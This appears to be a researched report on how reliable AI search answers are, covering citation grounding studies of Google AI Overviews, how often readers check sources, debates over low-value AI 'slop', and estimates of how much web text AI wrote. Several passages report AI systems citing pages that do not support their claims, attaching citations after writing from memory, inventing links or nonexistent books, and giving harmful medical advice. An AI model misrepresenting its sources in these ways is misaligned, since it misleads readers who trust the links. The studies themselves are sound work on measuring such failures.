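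It is less clear whether chatbots or search engines work better for repairs. infoDOCKET reports that Melumad and Yun think chatbots may be less useful than web search for learning how to do things. However, the experiments Hedrih describes measured the quality of written advice, and no participant had to grow vegetables. A person may write thin gardening advice and still plant beans well while following ChatGPT's instructions.

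Giving people a finished answer is a drawback when they are trying to learn, but it can be useful when they just need to get something done. Mittal and colleagues found that ChatGPT often supplied a finished meal plan or shopping list when people were supposed to be learning the principles. One participant, who had always found meal plans overwhelming, planned to keep using ChatGPT for them after the study. Someone with a dripping tap probably wants the same kind of help, and has little reason to learn much about taps if theirs drips once in ten years. Shah and Bender's case for friction is stronger when the same fault comes back every winter.

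Knowing a little about the subject also makes it easier to notice a bad answer. Someone who had loaded cargo into a 4Runner would have been more likely to question the tiny cargo figure that 23 people accepted. For a repair that could ruin something expensive, it is worth reading the manual for a few minutes first, even if the chatbot then supplies the steps.

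## Can the reader check an AI answer against its sources?

A link beside an AI answer helps the reader only if the linked page supports the answer. In early 2025, AI search tools often failed to link to the right page. For *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (Columbia Journalism Review, March 2025), the Tow Center gave eight tools excerpts from 200 news articles and asked them to identify each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The researchers had chosen excerpts that led Google to the original within its first three results. *The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026) gives the test's overall error rate as 60%, and Grok's as 94%. Some tools invented links or cited copies of an article on other sites.

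Those tools are now out of date, and tracing a quotation is an unusual task. Newer studies measure how well the cited pages support answers to ordinary questions.

### How researchers measure grounding

Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, had a language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, split each AI Overview into single claims. One overview opened with a sentence about the 2026 NFL Draft that gave its dates, its host city and its two main venues. The model turned this sentence into two claims, one about the dates and city and one about the venues. It turned the whole overview, which also had a schedule and a list of broadcasters, into 13 claims. Software then downloaded the pages the overview cited, and the model compared each claim with their text and gave it one of five labels:

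| Label | Example of a claim | What the cited pages contained | Share of all claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners* | The same fact | 84.6% |
| Vague | The 2026 Oscars should end at about 10:30 p.m. | An end time for the 2025 ceremony and a typical length | 4.4% |
| Ambiguous | Dan Levy's film *Good Grief* came out in 2024 | 2023 on one page and 2024 on another | 1.4% |
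| Incorrect | The Artemis II mission orbits the Moon | A statement that it loops around the Moon without entering orbit | 2.7% |
| Omitted | Tickets for the Coachella festival are on sale at AXS | Other ticket sellers, but not AXS | 7.0% |

The researchers treated clear and vague claims as supported and the other three kinds as unsupported. If the cited pages supported 12 of the 13 claims about the draft, the overview would score 92%. It would not count as fully supported under the stricter standard that Oumi used.

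The model can make mistakes both when it lists an overview's claims and when it judges them. The overview about the draft named ESPN as a broadcaster, but the model left ESPN out of its list, so nobody checked that fact. In a sample of 100 overviews, the model missed about 17% of the facts, although it invented none. It was better at judging claims, and agreed with human reviewers on 98 of 100 verdicts.

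### Two studies of AI Overviews

Xu and colleagues ran 55,393 trending queries through Google between 13 March and 21 April 2026. Roughly half were about sport. An AI Overview appeared for 13.7% of all queries and for 64.7% of those phrased as questions. The cited pages supported 89.0% of the 98,020 claims in these overviews. Another 4.1% conflicted with at least one cited page, and the model used to check the claims could not find the other 7.0% on any cited page.

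The pages supported every claim in 41.9% of the overviews and fewer than half the claims in 2.7%. If unsupported claims were spread at random, with 13 claims in each overview, only about 22% of the overviews would be fully supported (0.89¹³). Unsupported claims therefore cluster in some overviews.

The 11.0% rate of unsupported claims is probably too high. The software did not read pages on YouTube, Facebook, Reddit and similar sites, so it counted any claim that came only from one of them as unsupported. If those pages supported every claim they might have supported, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Weather forecasts also caused false alarms, because the temperatures on the cited pages had changed by the time the software downloaded them.

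Even 11.0% would be an improvement on older systems. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Wu and colleagues in which about 30% of statements from GPT-4o with web search lacked support. But that study was about medical references, and medical questions still produce much worse results than trending searches.

For *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) entered 3,611 health questions into Google in September 2026. The questions came from HealthBench, a set of realistic health conversations that OpenAI compiled to test AI systems. An AI Overview appeared for 96.4% of the questions. The researchers estimate that the cited pages supported only 56.7% of the checkable statements that had a citation. In one example, a parent asked whether to call a doctor about a child who had bumped their head. The overview included advice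 to keep the child awake, but none of the pages cited for that advice contained it.

A further 20.8% of all statements were factual claims with no citation. Overviews had no citations at all for 17.6% of high-risk questions, where a poor answer could do serious harm, compared with 6.4% of low-risk ones. In *Sources of Truth* (2026), a study of questions about mental health, 7.3% of answers from other AI products had no citation.

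### Why the results are so far apart

The subject alone does not explain the difference between 89% and 57%. Xu and colleagues found support for 94.8% of health claims, although they had only 74 health overviews. The HealthBench questions were much longer than ordinary searches, with a median of 31 words, and some combined several turns of a conversation. But length seems to matter only a little. When Agnoli and colleagues counted only single questions of up to 44 words, the uncorrected support rate rose from 47.1% to 49.9%.

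The rule about which pages count as support probably matters more. Xu and colleagues accepted a claim if any page cited in the overview supported it, while Agnoli and colleagues considered only the pages linked to that claim. If an overview gives the right dose of a medicine but links it to the wrong one of its eight cited pages, the claim passes under Xu's rule and fails under Agnoli's. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek sometimes used pages from their search results without citing them, so some information in their answers had no link to its source.

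The studies also divided the text differently. Agnoli and colleagues treated a whole paragraph or bullet point as one statement, and passed it if at least half of its factual sentences had support. If the page supports two of the three facts in a sentence, Xu and colleagues would count two successes and one failure, while Agnoli and colleagues would probably fail the whole sentence. But they would pass a paragraph with one supported and one unsupported sentence, so this difference could raise or lower the result.

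The checking model made mistakes too. Agnoli and colleagues used HallOumi, a public model from Oumi, and compared it with human judgements of 100 statements. It recognized 76.1% of the statements that people considered supported, and wrongly passed 9.1% of those they considered unsupported. If *s* is the true share of supported statements, the share that HallOumi passes should be

0.761*s* + 0.091(1 − *s*)

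HallOumi passed 47.1%. Setting the expression equal to 0.471 gives

*s* = (0.471 − 0.091) ÷ (0.761 − 0.091) ≈ 0.567

This is where the 56.7% comes from. With only 100 statements to calibrate the model, the true figure could be from about 45% to 69%, but even the top of that range is well below 89%.

Unreadable pages do not explain the gap either. Agnoli and colleagues set aside 2,618 statements because the software could not read a page that might have supported them. Their uncorrected support rate of 47.1% would be 56.5% if all of those statements had support and 38.8% if none did. Xu and colleagues counted such claims as unsupported, which lowered their support rate, so the two studies would probably be further apart if Xu and colleagues had set those claims aside too.

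A reader who opens every page that an overview cites, typically about eight, will usually find the claim on one of them. But if they click only the link beside a piece of health advice, there is a good chance the advice won't be on that page.

### Grounded answers and correct answers

HealthBench includes physicians' marking schemes, which list points a good answer should include and errors it should avoid. Agnoli and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 mark the overviews against these schemes to test their quality as medical answers. The overviews earned 38.2% of the available points overall, 54.2% of the accuracy points and 21.6% of the completeness points.

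The overviews lost most of their accuracy points for missing content, and they were shorter than the chatbot replies for which the physicians had written the schemes. But where physicians had named a specific inaccurate or harmful claim to avoid, 22.2% of the overviews made such a claim. An example is recommending blood level checks every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days. The overviews did much better on emergencies, referring people to care with appropriate urgency 94.9% of the time.

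An overview's support rate had almost no correlation (0.01) with its score for accuracy and completeness. Overviews with citations scored 39.2% on average, and those without scored 40.4%.

One possible reason is that the model often writes from memory and finds a link afterwards. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) distinguishes a correct citation, which supports the claim, from a faithful one, which the model used to write the claim. If a model remembers a liquid's boiling point and then links to a page that confirms it, the citation is correct but unfaithful. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, estimate that about one citation in seven was unfaithful when models answered questions based on Wikipedia. Training search agents with rewards for correct answers did not reduce the rate. An unfaithful citation can still help a reader check a fact, but it doesn't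 show that the model consulted the page before answering.

The scoring also makes a link between grounding and completeness hard to detect. An overview that makes two well-supported statements about a headache but omits the warning signs of a stroke gets full marks for grounding and few for completeness. Checking its citations would not reveal the omission. The result therefore does not show that checking individual claims is useless. Amani and colleagues found that claims without support in the search results tended to be less reliable, so a reader who cannot find a claim on the cited pages has good reason to doubt it.

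### Are the cited sites better than the search results?

Even a claim that its source supports can be wrong if the source is wrong. Researchers disagree about whether AI Overviews cite better or worse sites than those in the ordinary search results.

Aral and colleagues ran the same set of searches in 2024 and 2025, eventually covering 243 countries. They looked up the linked sites in Media Bias/Fact Check, a database that rates the reliability of media sources. AI Overviews linked to a smaller share of highly credible sites than the ordinary results did, and to a larger share of sites with medium or low credibility, which the researchers grouped together. But the database had ratings for only about a fifth of the links.

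Xu and colleagues found the opposite. They used a score from 0 to 1 that combines several sets of ratings of news sites, and the sites cited in AI Overviews averaged 0.732, compared with 0.611 for first-page results. However, their first pages had about 32 links each, and half of those links went to social media and other sites where users post their own material. Few people read that far down. When the researchers compared the overviews with only the top results, the advantage disappeared:

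| Search results included | Average score of sites cited in AI Overviews | Average score of search results |
|---|---|---|
| First link | 0.740 | 0.777 |
| First three links | 0.736 | 0.753 |
| First five links | 0.734 | 0.740 |
| First ten links | 0.730 | 0.696 |
| Whole first page | 0.728 | 0.618 |

The scores for AI Overviews vary slightly because each row includes only searches with at least one scored site on both sides.

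Agnoli and colleagues compared the overviews with the top five search results, which helps explain why they preferred ordinary search. They assessed individual pages using two checklists for health websites, which cover such things as whether a page names a qualified author, gives its sources and dates, and discloses who paid for it. The ordinary results did better on four of six criteria and about the same on the other two, but all the differences were small. The Cleveland Clinic, an American hospital group, accounted for 8.0% of the ordinary results and 4.7% of the overviews' citations. WebMD, a commercial health site, accounted for 1.4% of the ordinary results and 2.0% of the citations.

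These findings are compatible with those of Xu and colleagues, because the top few search results are about as reliable as the sites an AI Overview cites, or slightly more so, and the rest of the page is worse. The conflict with Aral and colleagues is harder to resolve. Xu and colleagues repeated their full-page comparison using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, and the sites AI Overviews cited were still rated more reliable, so the choice of ratings database does not fully explain the conflict. Google may have improved its choice of sources between 2025 and spring 2026. The two teams also used different queries, and Xu and colleagues searched only from the United States.

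None of these measures suits household questions well. The ratings mostly cover news sites, and the score that Xu and colleagues used does not include nfl.com, the official site for many of their sports queries. An owner who asks about descaling a coffee machine needs to know whether a page comes from the manufacturer, and they can see that from the web address without any rating.

### How often readers check

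Most people who use AI say they check its answers at least sometimes. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,000 regular users in the United States in May 2025. Only 39 said they never checked, and 14 said they always did. The most common methods were looking for more information online and reviewing the sources the AI had given.

Browsing records suggest that people open those sources much less often. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, tracked the web browsing of 900 US adults during March 2025. People clicked a source cited in an AI Overview on about 1% of their visits to results pages with an overview. They clicked an ordinary result on 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without an overview.

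The 1% figure is probably a little low, because the researchers counted clicks on only the first three cited sources. They also collected the search pages in April, and some links may have changed by then. The data are from well before Google made its links clearer in October 2026. Some of the 8% who clicked an ordinary result may have been checking the overview, and many other people had no need to check because they had searched for something trivial. Still, even a rate several times higher would mean people read most AI Overviews without opening a source.

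People do not check much more when they have a reason to. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked only 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine mid-2025 chatbots, a task that should have encouraged checking. The students engaged most with ChatGPT's references, but they hovered over only about 22% of them and clicked about 12%. They were mostly satisfied with the answers anyway.

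Whether someone checks an AI answer seems to depend more on the person than on the answer. In Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne's *The Decision to Verify* (2026), 199 people answered six factual questions with help from a chatbot that was wrong half the time, and they were free to look elsewhere. Some always checked and others never did, largely depending on how much they already trusted chatbots. People who consulted a second AI tended to get more answers right, but people who used web search did not. The questions were obscure, such as which country has the most forest per person, so an ordinary search may not have settled them quickly.

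A citation can affect readers who never open it. Aral and colleagues describe a large experiment in which links made people trust AI search results more, even when the links were wrong or invented. Links therefore do little to protect readers who take their presence as proof.

### Labels instead of links

If few people open sources, a chatbot could instead show how reliable its answer is. Warren and colleagues tested this idea in June 2025 and published the results in October 2026. They showed 5,151 US adults a screenshot of a chatbot's answer about caring for a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Half of the answer versions were wrong. Each group's screenshot also included a confidence label, a percentage, source icons, sources combined with cautious or confident wording, or nothing extra.

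People were bad at spotting wrong answers. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the accuracy of correct answers at 3.78 on average and incorrect ones at 3.63. One incorrect answer recommended watering a snake plant every day, and another gave a starting dose of a drug that was five times too high. People who saw an indication of confidence gave an average rating of 3.77 when confidence was high and 3.62 when it was low. A few words about confidence therefore changed ratings about as much as the answer's correctness did.

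Whether people saw labels, percentages or sources made little difference, and their ratings often did not differ from those of people who saw no indicator. Once the researchers revealed whether the answer was correct, the type of indicator no longer had a detectable effect on trust. Trust fell further when an answer presented with high confidence turned out to be wrong.

Participants saw only one screenshot, could not click anything and did not have to act on the answer. The experiment therefore shows that source icons do little on their own, but it did not test whether the sources would help someone who opened them. In separate interviews, people said they wanted to see the relevant excerpt beside the claim, because finding it on a long page took too much effort.

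Some Google links already contain a piece of the cited text so that the browser can jump to the right passage. Checking a single date with such a link takes one click and a few seconds, no longer than an ordinary search. Checking a ten-step procedure takes more work, because the reader has to compare every step and look for any the AI left out. By then they have read the original instructions and may as well follow those.

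## Two views of what low-value AI content does to information

Checking an AI answer against its sources is only useful if some of the sources are good. People who study low-value AI content disagree about whether it makes good sources harder to find. Some regard it as pollution that harms everyone who uses the web. Others think most of it will go unread, like most earlier online junk.

### The case that slop pollutes the web

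The pollution argument starts from the claim that AI content is easier to produce than to check. A plausible guide to replacing a boiler's pressure valve is now almost free to write, but checking it still requires someone who knows about boilers or tries the steps on one. *AI Slop and the Information Ecosystem* (Weedon, François and Ponak, 2026), which reports on a meeting of 20 researchers, journalists, campaigners and industry staff at Columbia University, discusses, among other comparisons, one with spam, which is cheap to send and expensive to filter.

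Shah and Bender described the web in 2024 as an ecosystem that AI-generated text and images endanger. In a conference talk the same month, *Meaning making with artificial agents, synthetic media, and pollution*, Bender (2024) distinguished effects on individuals from effects on the whole system. A wrong guide harms someone who follows it, but it can also harm people who never open it, because they have more pages to sort through and less reason to trust any of them.

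Jason Koebler, a journalist at the technology site 404 Media, has reported on slop since 2023. In 404 Media's *AI Job Loss Research Ignores How AI Is Utterly Destroying the Internet* (March 2026), he argued that AI slop and AI pornography were "destroying discoverability on the internet" and costing writers, musicians and website owners money. He wrote that studies of AI and employment missed this damage because they looked only at respectable uses of AI. Willison quotes a later essay in which Koebler describes a "Zombie Internet", where people, bots and people using AI talk to one another. Koebler finds it exhausting to keep working out which is which.

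Some careful authors say they are already losing their audience. Weedon and colleagues describe YouTube channels that publish AI-narrated history videos more than three hours long, one of which had 2.3 million views. Pete Kelly, who runs the channel History Time, complained that a rival could now do in a day what used to take six months, and get the facts wrong. The French Whisperer, another history creator, said his views had fallen by about 60% in a year and blamed slop. The drop may have had other causes, such as changes in YouTube's recommendations, so his experience shows what the harm might look like but not how common it is.

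### Akerlof's used cars

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) explains how bad goods can drive out good ones. "Lemon" is American slang for a bad car. The owner of a used car knows whether it is a lemon, but a buyer does not, so good and bad cars sell for the same price. Owners of good cars then keep them, which lowers the average quality of the cars on sale and makes buyers offer even less.

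His numerical example is easier to follow in dollars. Suppose used cars are worth anywhere from $0 to $2,000 to their owners, spread evenly, and each is worth half as much again to a buyer. If buyers could see the quality, every car could change hands at a price that suited both sides. But at a price of $1,000, only people whose cars are worth $1,000 or less to them will sell. Those cars are worth $500 on average to their owners and $750 to buyers, so nobody will pay $1,000. The same thing happens at any price *p* up to $2,000:

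average value to a buyer = 1.5 × *p*/2 = 0.75*p*

Buyers always get less than they pay for, so no cars are sold at all.

On the web, most readers pay nothing, and advertisers pay the publisher for each visit. A guide that its writer tested earns about as much per visit as an untested one but costs more to produce. *The Economics of Information Pollution in the Age of AI* (2025) applies Akerlof's argument directly, describing generative AI as a technology that makes "lemons" cheaper to produce relative to "peaches", or good content.

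The web differs from a used-car lot in ways that support both sides of the dispute. An owner who refuses to sell a good car still has the car, but no one can use a guide that a discouraged author never writes. On the other hand, a reader who dislikes one page can open another for free, while someone who buys a bad car is stuck with it.

Akerlof also listed remedies, including guarantees, licences and brand names. A brand name lets disappointed customers retaliate by not buying again. Because a manufacturer's manual comes with a brand and often a guarantee, slop is little threat to it, but a much greater threat to an independent writer whom readers have never heard of.

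Brands protect readers only if their owners check what they publish. In May 2025 the Chicago Sun-Times printed an AI-generated summer reading list that credited real authors with books that do not exist. The newspaper's owner had licensed the section from another company and, according to a 404 Media report that Willison quotes, had not reviewed it.

Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet (2025), in *The impact of AI and digital platforms on the information ecosystem*, turned similar worries into a mathematical model. Publishers earn money from visits and choose how much true and false content to produce. A share *ω* of readers can tell the difference, and false content costs a fraction *θ* of what true content costs. In the simplest version, where both groups of readers value new information equally, publishers produce only true content if

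*ω* + *θ* ≥ 1

If three-quarters of readers can spot false content and it costs 40% as much to produce as true content, the sum is 1.15 (0.75 + 0.40) and nobody publishes false content. If AI cuts the cost to 10%, the sum falls to 0.85. If readers' attention responds to new content as the economists assume in their charts, 89% of new content would then be false.

These inputs are only examples, and the economists leave measuring the real ones to future research. The economist Wei Li objects in *Discussion of "The impact of AI and digital platforms"* (2025) that without realistic numbers, readers cannot tell how large the effects might be or which matter most. AI could also raise *ω* by helping readers spot falsehoods, although Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet suspect that it currently does more to help people create them.

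The model leaves out reputation, so a publisher who prints falsehoods suffers no later loss. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet acknowledge that this omission may matter. They cite a 2025 field study by Campante and colleagues, in which greater concern about AI misinformation reduced trust in news overall but increased demand for the most trusted sources. Akerlof's argument about brand names would predict the same. This effect benefits established publishers but does not help careful authors who are still unknown.

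### The case that most slop goes unread

The best-known argument against these fears, made by Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) in *Misinformation reloaded?*, is about misinformation rather than slop. They argued that demand, not supply, limits how much misinformation people consume. False stories were already cheap to produce and free to read, yet the average internet user saw very few of them. A small group of very active people consumed most of them, typically strong partisans or people with little trust in institutions. By this argument, AI would increase the supply of misinformation but not the time people have to read it.

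They also doubted that better-written falsehoods would change much, because most people get their news from a few familiar outlets and would never see them. AI can improve reliable journalism too. They calculated that, because people see so much more reliable content than misleading content, AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable news to benefit misinformation more. Their evidence came mostly from wealthy democracies, and they accepted that the effects might be worse elsewhere.

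The predictions have been fairly accurate for politics. Weedon and colleagues cite research suggesting that people made little use of generative AI for large-scale misinformation during the 2024 elections, and they describe the evidence of a general decline in information quality as uneven.

The argument about demand is weaker for routine queries. People who read conspiracy theories usually want them, while someone who searches for how to bleed a radiator wants correct instructions and may get slop by accident. Limited attention doesn't protect that person either, because a bad guide takes up time they could have spent on a good one. Simon and colleagues also set aside the worry, which they attribute to Shah and Bender among others, that AI gives well-meaning users plausible but false information. They saw no clear way for such mistakes to spread and become a serious risk to society, but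 a wrong answer about a radiator can cause a leak without spreading.

People do seem to reject AI content when they can easily recognize and avoid it. OpenAI's video app Sora offered only AI-generated clips. According to Weedon and colleagues, its users peaked at about a million and then fell by more than half, and OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it would close the app. They note that similar material appears to thrive when mixed with videos made by people. This fits both Akerlof's account and the argument about demand, since low-quality goods sell best when buyers can't identify them.

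Other scholars think some slop is worth having. In *Why Slop Matters*, Kommers, Duede and colleagues (2026) argue that people want more content than humans can supply, especially on subjects with too few readers to be worth a human author's time. AI can write a repair guide for a discontinued sewing machine that only a few hundred people still own, for example, but it is also most likely to make mistakes about machines like that.

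Kommers and colleagues also defend slop as popular culture. In 1939 the critic Clement Greenberg dismissed Norman Rockwell's illustrations as kitsch, but Rockwell now has his own museum. The defence is reasonable for "Shrimp Jesus", a surreal series of AI images that spread on Facebook in 2024, because people can enjoy a picture without believing it. It is harder to apply to instructions for wiring a plug, which have to be right. *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (2026), a study of how people understand slop, leaves open whether slop is waste, cultural expression or a mixture.

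A stronger argument for AI content in general is that it helps people who know a subject but write badly or in a second language. Weedon and colleagues point out that editing and translation used to be too expensive for many writers. An experienced plumber who gets help with grammar can publish a better guide, but a crude attempt to remove AI text from the web would remove that guide too.

### What a filter does to the numbers

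Suppose 90% of the pages on a subject are junk. Someone who opens them at random will need to open 1 ÷ 0.10 = 10 pages on average to find a good one. If a search engine removes 95% of the junk and none of the good pages, then 10 good pages and 4.5 junk pages remain of every 100, and the average falls to 14.5 ÷ 10 = 1.45.

The 90% is an example, not a measurement. The table shows what happens if other things change:

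| Situation | Good pages left | Junk pages left | Average number opened to find a good one | Chance that the first page opened is junk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 10 | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| Filter removes 95% of junk | 10 | 4.5 | 1.45 | 31% |
| Ten times as much junk, same filter | 10 | 45 | 5.5 | 82% |
| Ten times as much junk, filter removes 99.5% | 10 | 4.5 | 1.45 | 31% |
| Original amount of junk, half as many good pages, 95% filter | 5 | 4.5 | 1.9 | 47% |

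With a good filter, readers may see far less junk than its share of the web suggests. But if the amount of junk grows tenfold, the filter must let through a tenth of the share it did before to keep results the same. Filtering also can't replace good pages that nobody wrote.

The average number of pages opened also applies only if readers can recognize a good page. If they can't and trust the first page they open, the last column is more relevant. Real search engines do somewhat better than these figures because they also put the pages they rate highest at the top.

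It is hard to build a filter that recognizes slop from the text alone. *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025) points out that human writing can read like slop and some AI writing does not. According to Weedon and colleagues, professional editors in that study judged news articles mainly on style and relevance, and answers to questions mainly on accuracy and structure. Automated tools could not reliably reproduce the editors' judgements. A search engine can also use evidence from outside the text, such as which other sites link to a page.

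Filtering by date or by the use of AI is simpler, but it also removes good pages. 404 Media's *AI Slop*, a list of the site's reporting, includes a November 2025 article about Slop Evader, a browser extension that limits searches to the web as it was before ChatGPT. This excludes chatbot text along with every guide to a product launched since. *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (2026) uses a mathematical model to study rules that require creators to label AI content. Such rules discourage people from using AI, which raises overall content quality when AI's work is worse than people's and lowers it when AI's work is better. As AI improves, it makes more sense to filter by quality than by origin.

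*Stemming the Flood of Information Pollution* (Hopke, 2026) proposes human curation as a remedy for AI-generated images and video on social media. For household questions, that could mean a list of trustworthy repair sites. Such a list doesn't have to grow as the amount of slop grows, but someone has to pay to maintain it.

Companies that filter slop may also help fund it. Weedon and colleagues describe AI-generated French news sites whose operators learned to get their stories into Google Discover, a feed of recommended articles. One false story, which claimed that French banknotes were about to disappear, reached millions of phones. Some operators could earn thousands of euros a day from Google's own advertising service.

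Others carry on despite earning very little. A teenager in Burkina Faso made a fake video of a coup in France that got more than 12 million views on Facebook and earned him €7. He then used the publicity to sell lessons in making AI videos for about €10 an hour. A historian who spends six months on a video could not live on such earnings. Platforms can change these incentives without banning AI. In 2025, YouTube stopped sharing advertising revenue with channels that were clearly mass-producing slop.

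Careful authors can lose income even if filters work perfectly, because people may read AI answers instead of visiting their sites. In a 1980 paper with Sanford Grossman, Stiglitz argued that if market prices reflected all available information, nobody would have a reason to pay to collect it. He told Fortune (2026) that his work with Ventura-Bolet extends that argument to AI companies that take publishers' material without paying for it.

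The dispute therefore comes down to how much slop gets past the filters to readers, how much of it enters AI answers and the training data of later models, and whether people keep producing good sources.

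## How much low-value AI content is there, and does it reach readers?

Researchers can estimate how much of the web's text AI helped to write, but this doesn't measure how much text is poor or how much poor AI text people see. The estimate includes a technician's tested repair guide that a chatbot tidied up, as well as pages that hardly anyone opens. It leaves out bad guides that people wrote unaided. Researchers know most about the amount of AI text and least about what people see.

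### How detectors recognize AI text

Language models tend to produce likely words, so another model can help detect their output by measuring how predictable it is. Binoculars, a free detector, measures how hard a text is for one model to predict, then divides the result by how hard one model's predictions are for another to predict. The division adjusts for unusual subjects, on which any text would be hard to predict. A low score suggests that the text is AI-generated.

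Very familiar human writing can also get a low score. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) tested a system based on Binoculars on websites from 2014. The system made few mistakes, but it classified a site that hosts the Bible as machine-written, probably because language models have seen the text so often.

The company Pangram instead trains its detectors on examples of human, AI-edited and AI-written text, so that the detectors learn which habits of style distinguish the three. Readers can see some of these habits themselves, such as frequent em dashes. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) found in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* that em dashes had become about twice as common on web pages since 2023. But people use em dashes too, so a single habit like this can't show that AI wrote a page.

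Detectors also fall behind as models improve. In September 2026 He and Govindan generated 67 sites with the website builder Wix, and their system recognized none of them as AI-generated, although it had caught nearly all the Wix sites they made in 2025. It also missed every site they created with GPT-6 Sol or Claude Opus 5.5. Pangram's commercial detector recognized all the new Wix sites, but checking 100,000 sites with it would cost more than $100,000, while Binoculars would cost about $300.

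### Why small error rates matter

Suppose 500 of 10,000 sites are machine-written. A detector catches all 500 but wrongly flags 1% of the other 9,500, which is 95 sites. It then flags 595 sites, and 95 ÷ 595 ≈ 16% of those are the work of people. He and Govindan use this example to explain why they wanted a much lower rate of false alarms. The table shows what happens at other rates:

| Human-written sites wrongly flagged | AI share the detector reports (true share 5%) | Share of flags that are wrong |
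|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5.1% | 2% |
| 1% | 6.0% | 16% |
| 4.5% | 9.3% | 46% |
| 28.5% | 32.1% | 84% |

In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), Visokay, Pan and colleagues set Open Pangram, a free version of Pangram's detector, to flag 1% of the human texts in standard tests. On real web pages from before 2022, it flagged 4.5% of those in English and 28.5% of those that combined English with another language.

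Nearly all of these flags must have been mistakes, because there was little AI text online at the time. As a check, the researchers ran Pangram's commercial detector on 20,100 of the early pages. Open Pangram had flagged 1,593 of those pages. The commercial detector flagged only two, neither of which Open Pangram had flagged.

A detector that misses AI text makes the share look too small. Visokay and colleagues corrected for both false alarms and misses, using the early pages to estimate the former and collections of known AI text to estimate the latter.

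### How much of the web AI helped to write

The best evidence on new websites comes from the Internet Archive, which stores dated copies of web pages. For *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) sampled archived English-language pages for each month from August 2022 to May 2025 and ran Pangram's commercial detector on the longest paragraph of each page. By mid-2025, the detector classified about 35% of new sites as AI-generated or AI-assisted, up from almost none before ChatGPT.

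Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI writing or substantial AI editing in 10% of a sample of 10,000 English-language pages from July 2026. The pages came from Common Crawl, a public archive whose text AI developers use to train models. Among pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's launch, the share was 35%. However, the Pew Research Center reports that its software could read a date on only 10–15% of pages in the samples, and that those pages may not be typical.

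Visokay and colleagues analysed 5.1 million pages from the same archive and got much higher figures. They estimate that in August 2026, AI had written or edited text on about 24% of all pages and on 33% of English-only pages. Both teams used Open Pangram, and their latest samples were only a month apart.

Much of the gap between 10% and 33% comes from what they counted. Visokay and colleagues left out pages with less than 500 characters of main text, which removed about 42% of the archive, and they added an estimate of the AI text that the detector had missed. Suppose the short pages contained no AI text and the detector caught 72% of the rest, as it did in one test. A simple count would then find

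33% × 0.58 × 0.72 ≈ 14%

Pew also seems to have used a stricter cut-off, since it flagged only about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT. The stricter cut-off could explain most of the remaining difference.

Visokay and colleagues' overall estimate has a narrow range, 22.9–24.4%, but that range depends on how well they estimated how much AI text the detectors missed. Binoculars, the second detector they used for pages with English text, did hardly better than chance on those pages. The estimate therefore depends mostly on Open Pangram, which caught only 36% of the AI text in tests in other languages.

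He and Govindan asked more narrowly how many sites consist mostly of machine-written articles, guides and similar prose. They judged each site on 15 pages, which cut the share of human-written sites wrongly flagged to 0.12%. Of the sites that first appeared in their sample in late 2022, 2.0% were mostly machine-written. That share rose to 25.0% in the first half of 2025 and was 20.9% between January and July 2026. They suspect that it only appeared to fall because their detector misses text from newer models.

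Marketing firms give higher figures. *SlopShape* (2026), a study of company blogs, cites Graphite's estimate that AI writes roughly half of new English-language articles and Ahrefs' estimate that about three-quarters of new pages involve some AI. A page can count towards Ahrefs' figure even if a person wrote most of it.

| Study | What the researchers counted | Date | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
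| Dolezal and colleagues | New websites in English, AI-generated or AI-assisted | Mid-2025 | About 35% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | All English-language pages | July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English-language pages dated after ChatGPT's launch | July 2026 | 35% |
| Visokay and colleagues | All pages with at least 500 characters of text | August 2026 | About 24% |
| He and Govindan | New sites with mostly machine-written prose in English | January–July 2026 | At least 21% |

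The best-supported estimate of the AI share of new English-language pages in 2025 is about a third. The share may well be higher in 2026, because Visokay and colleagues found that AI text was spreading through the archive almost twice as fast after January 2025 as in the two years before.

AI text has spread unevenly across the web. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 29.5% of pages on .com addresses contain it, compared with about 6% on .gov and .edu addresses, which belong mainly to American government bodies and universities. They also ranked sites by the number and importance of the other sites that link to them. The share was 11.6% for the few hundred best-connected sites and 27.5% for the least connected, which include small businesses and personal sites. A person who follows links from well-known sites will therefore see a smaller share of AI text than the average across all pages.

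### American newspapers

Newspapers have editors, so readers might expect them to check articles more than an anonymous website would. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) collected 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers published online between June and September 2025. Pangram, a commercial detector, labelled 5.2% of them as AI-generated and 3.9% as a mixture of human and AI writing, for a total of 9.1%.

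False positives probably explain little of this. An independent test measured the detector's false-positive rate at 0.08%, which would mean that about 140 of the roughly 17,000 flagged articles were flagged wrongly. Some of the researchers work for Pangram, the detector's maker, but a rival detector, GPTZero, gave the same result as Pangram's for 88% of a sample of 1,000 articles.

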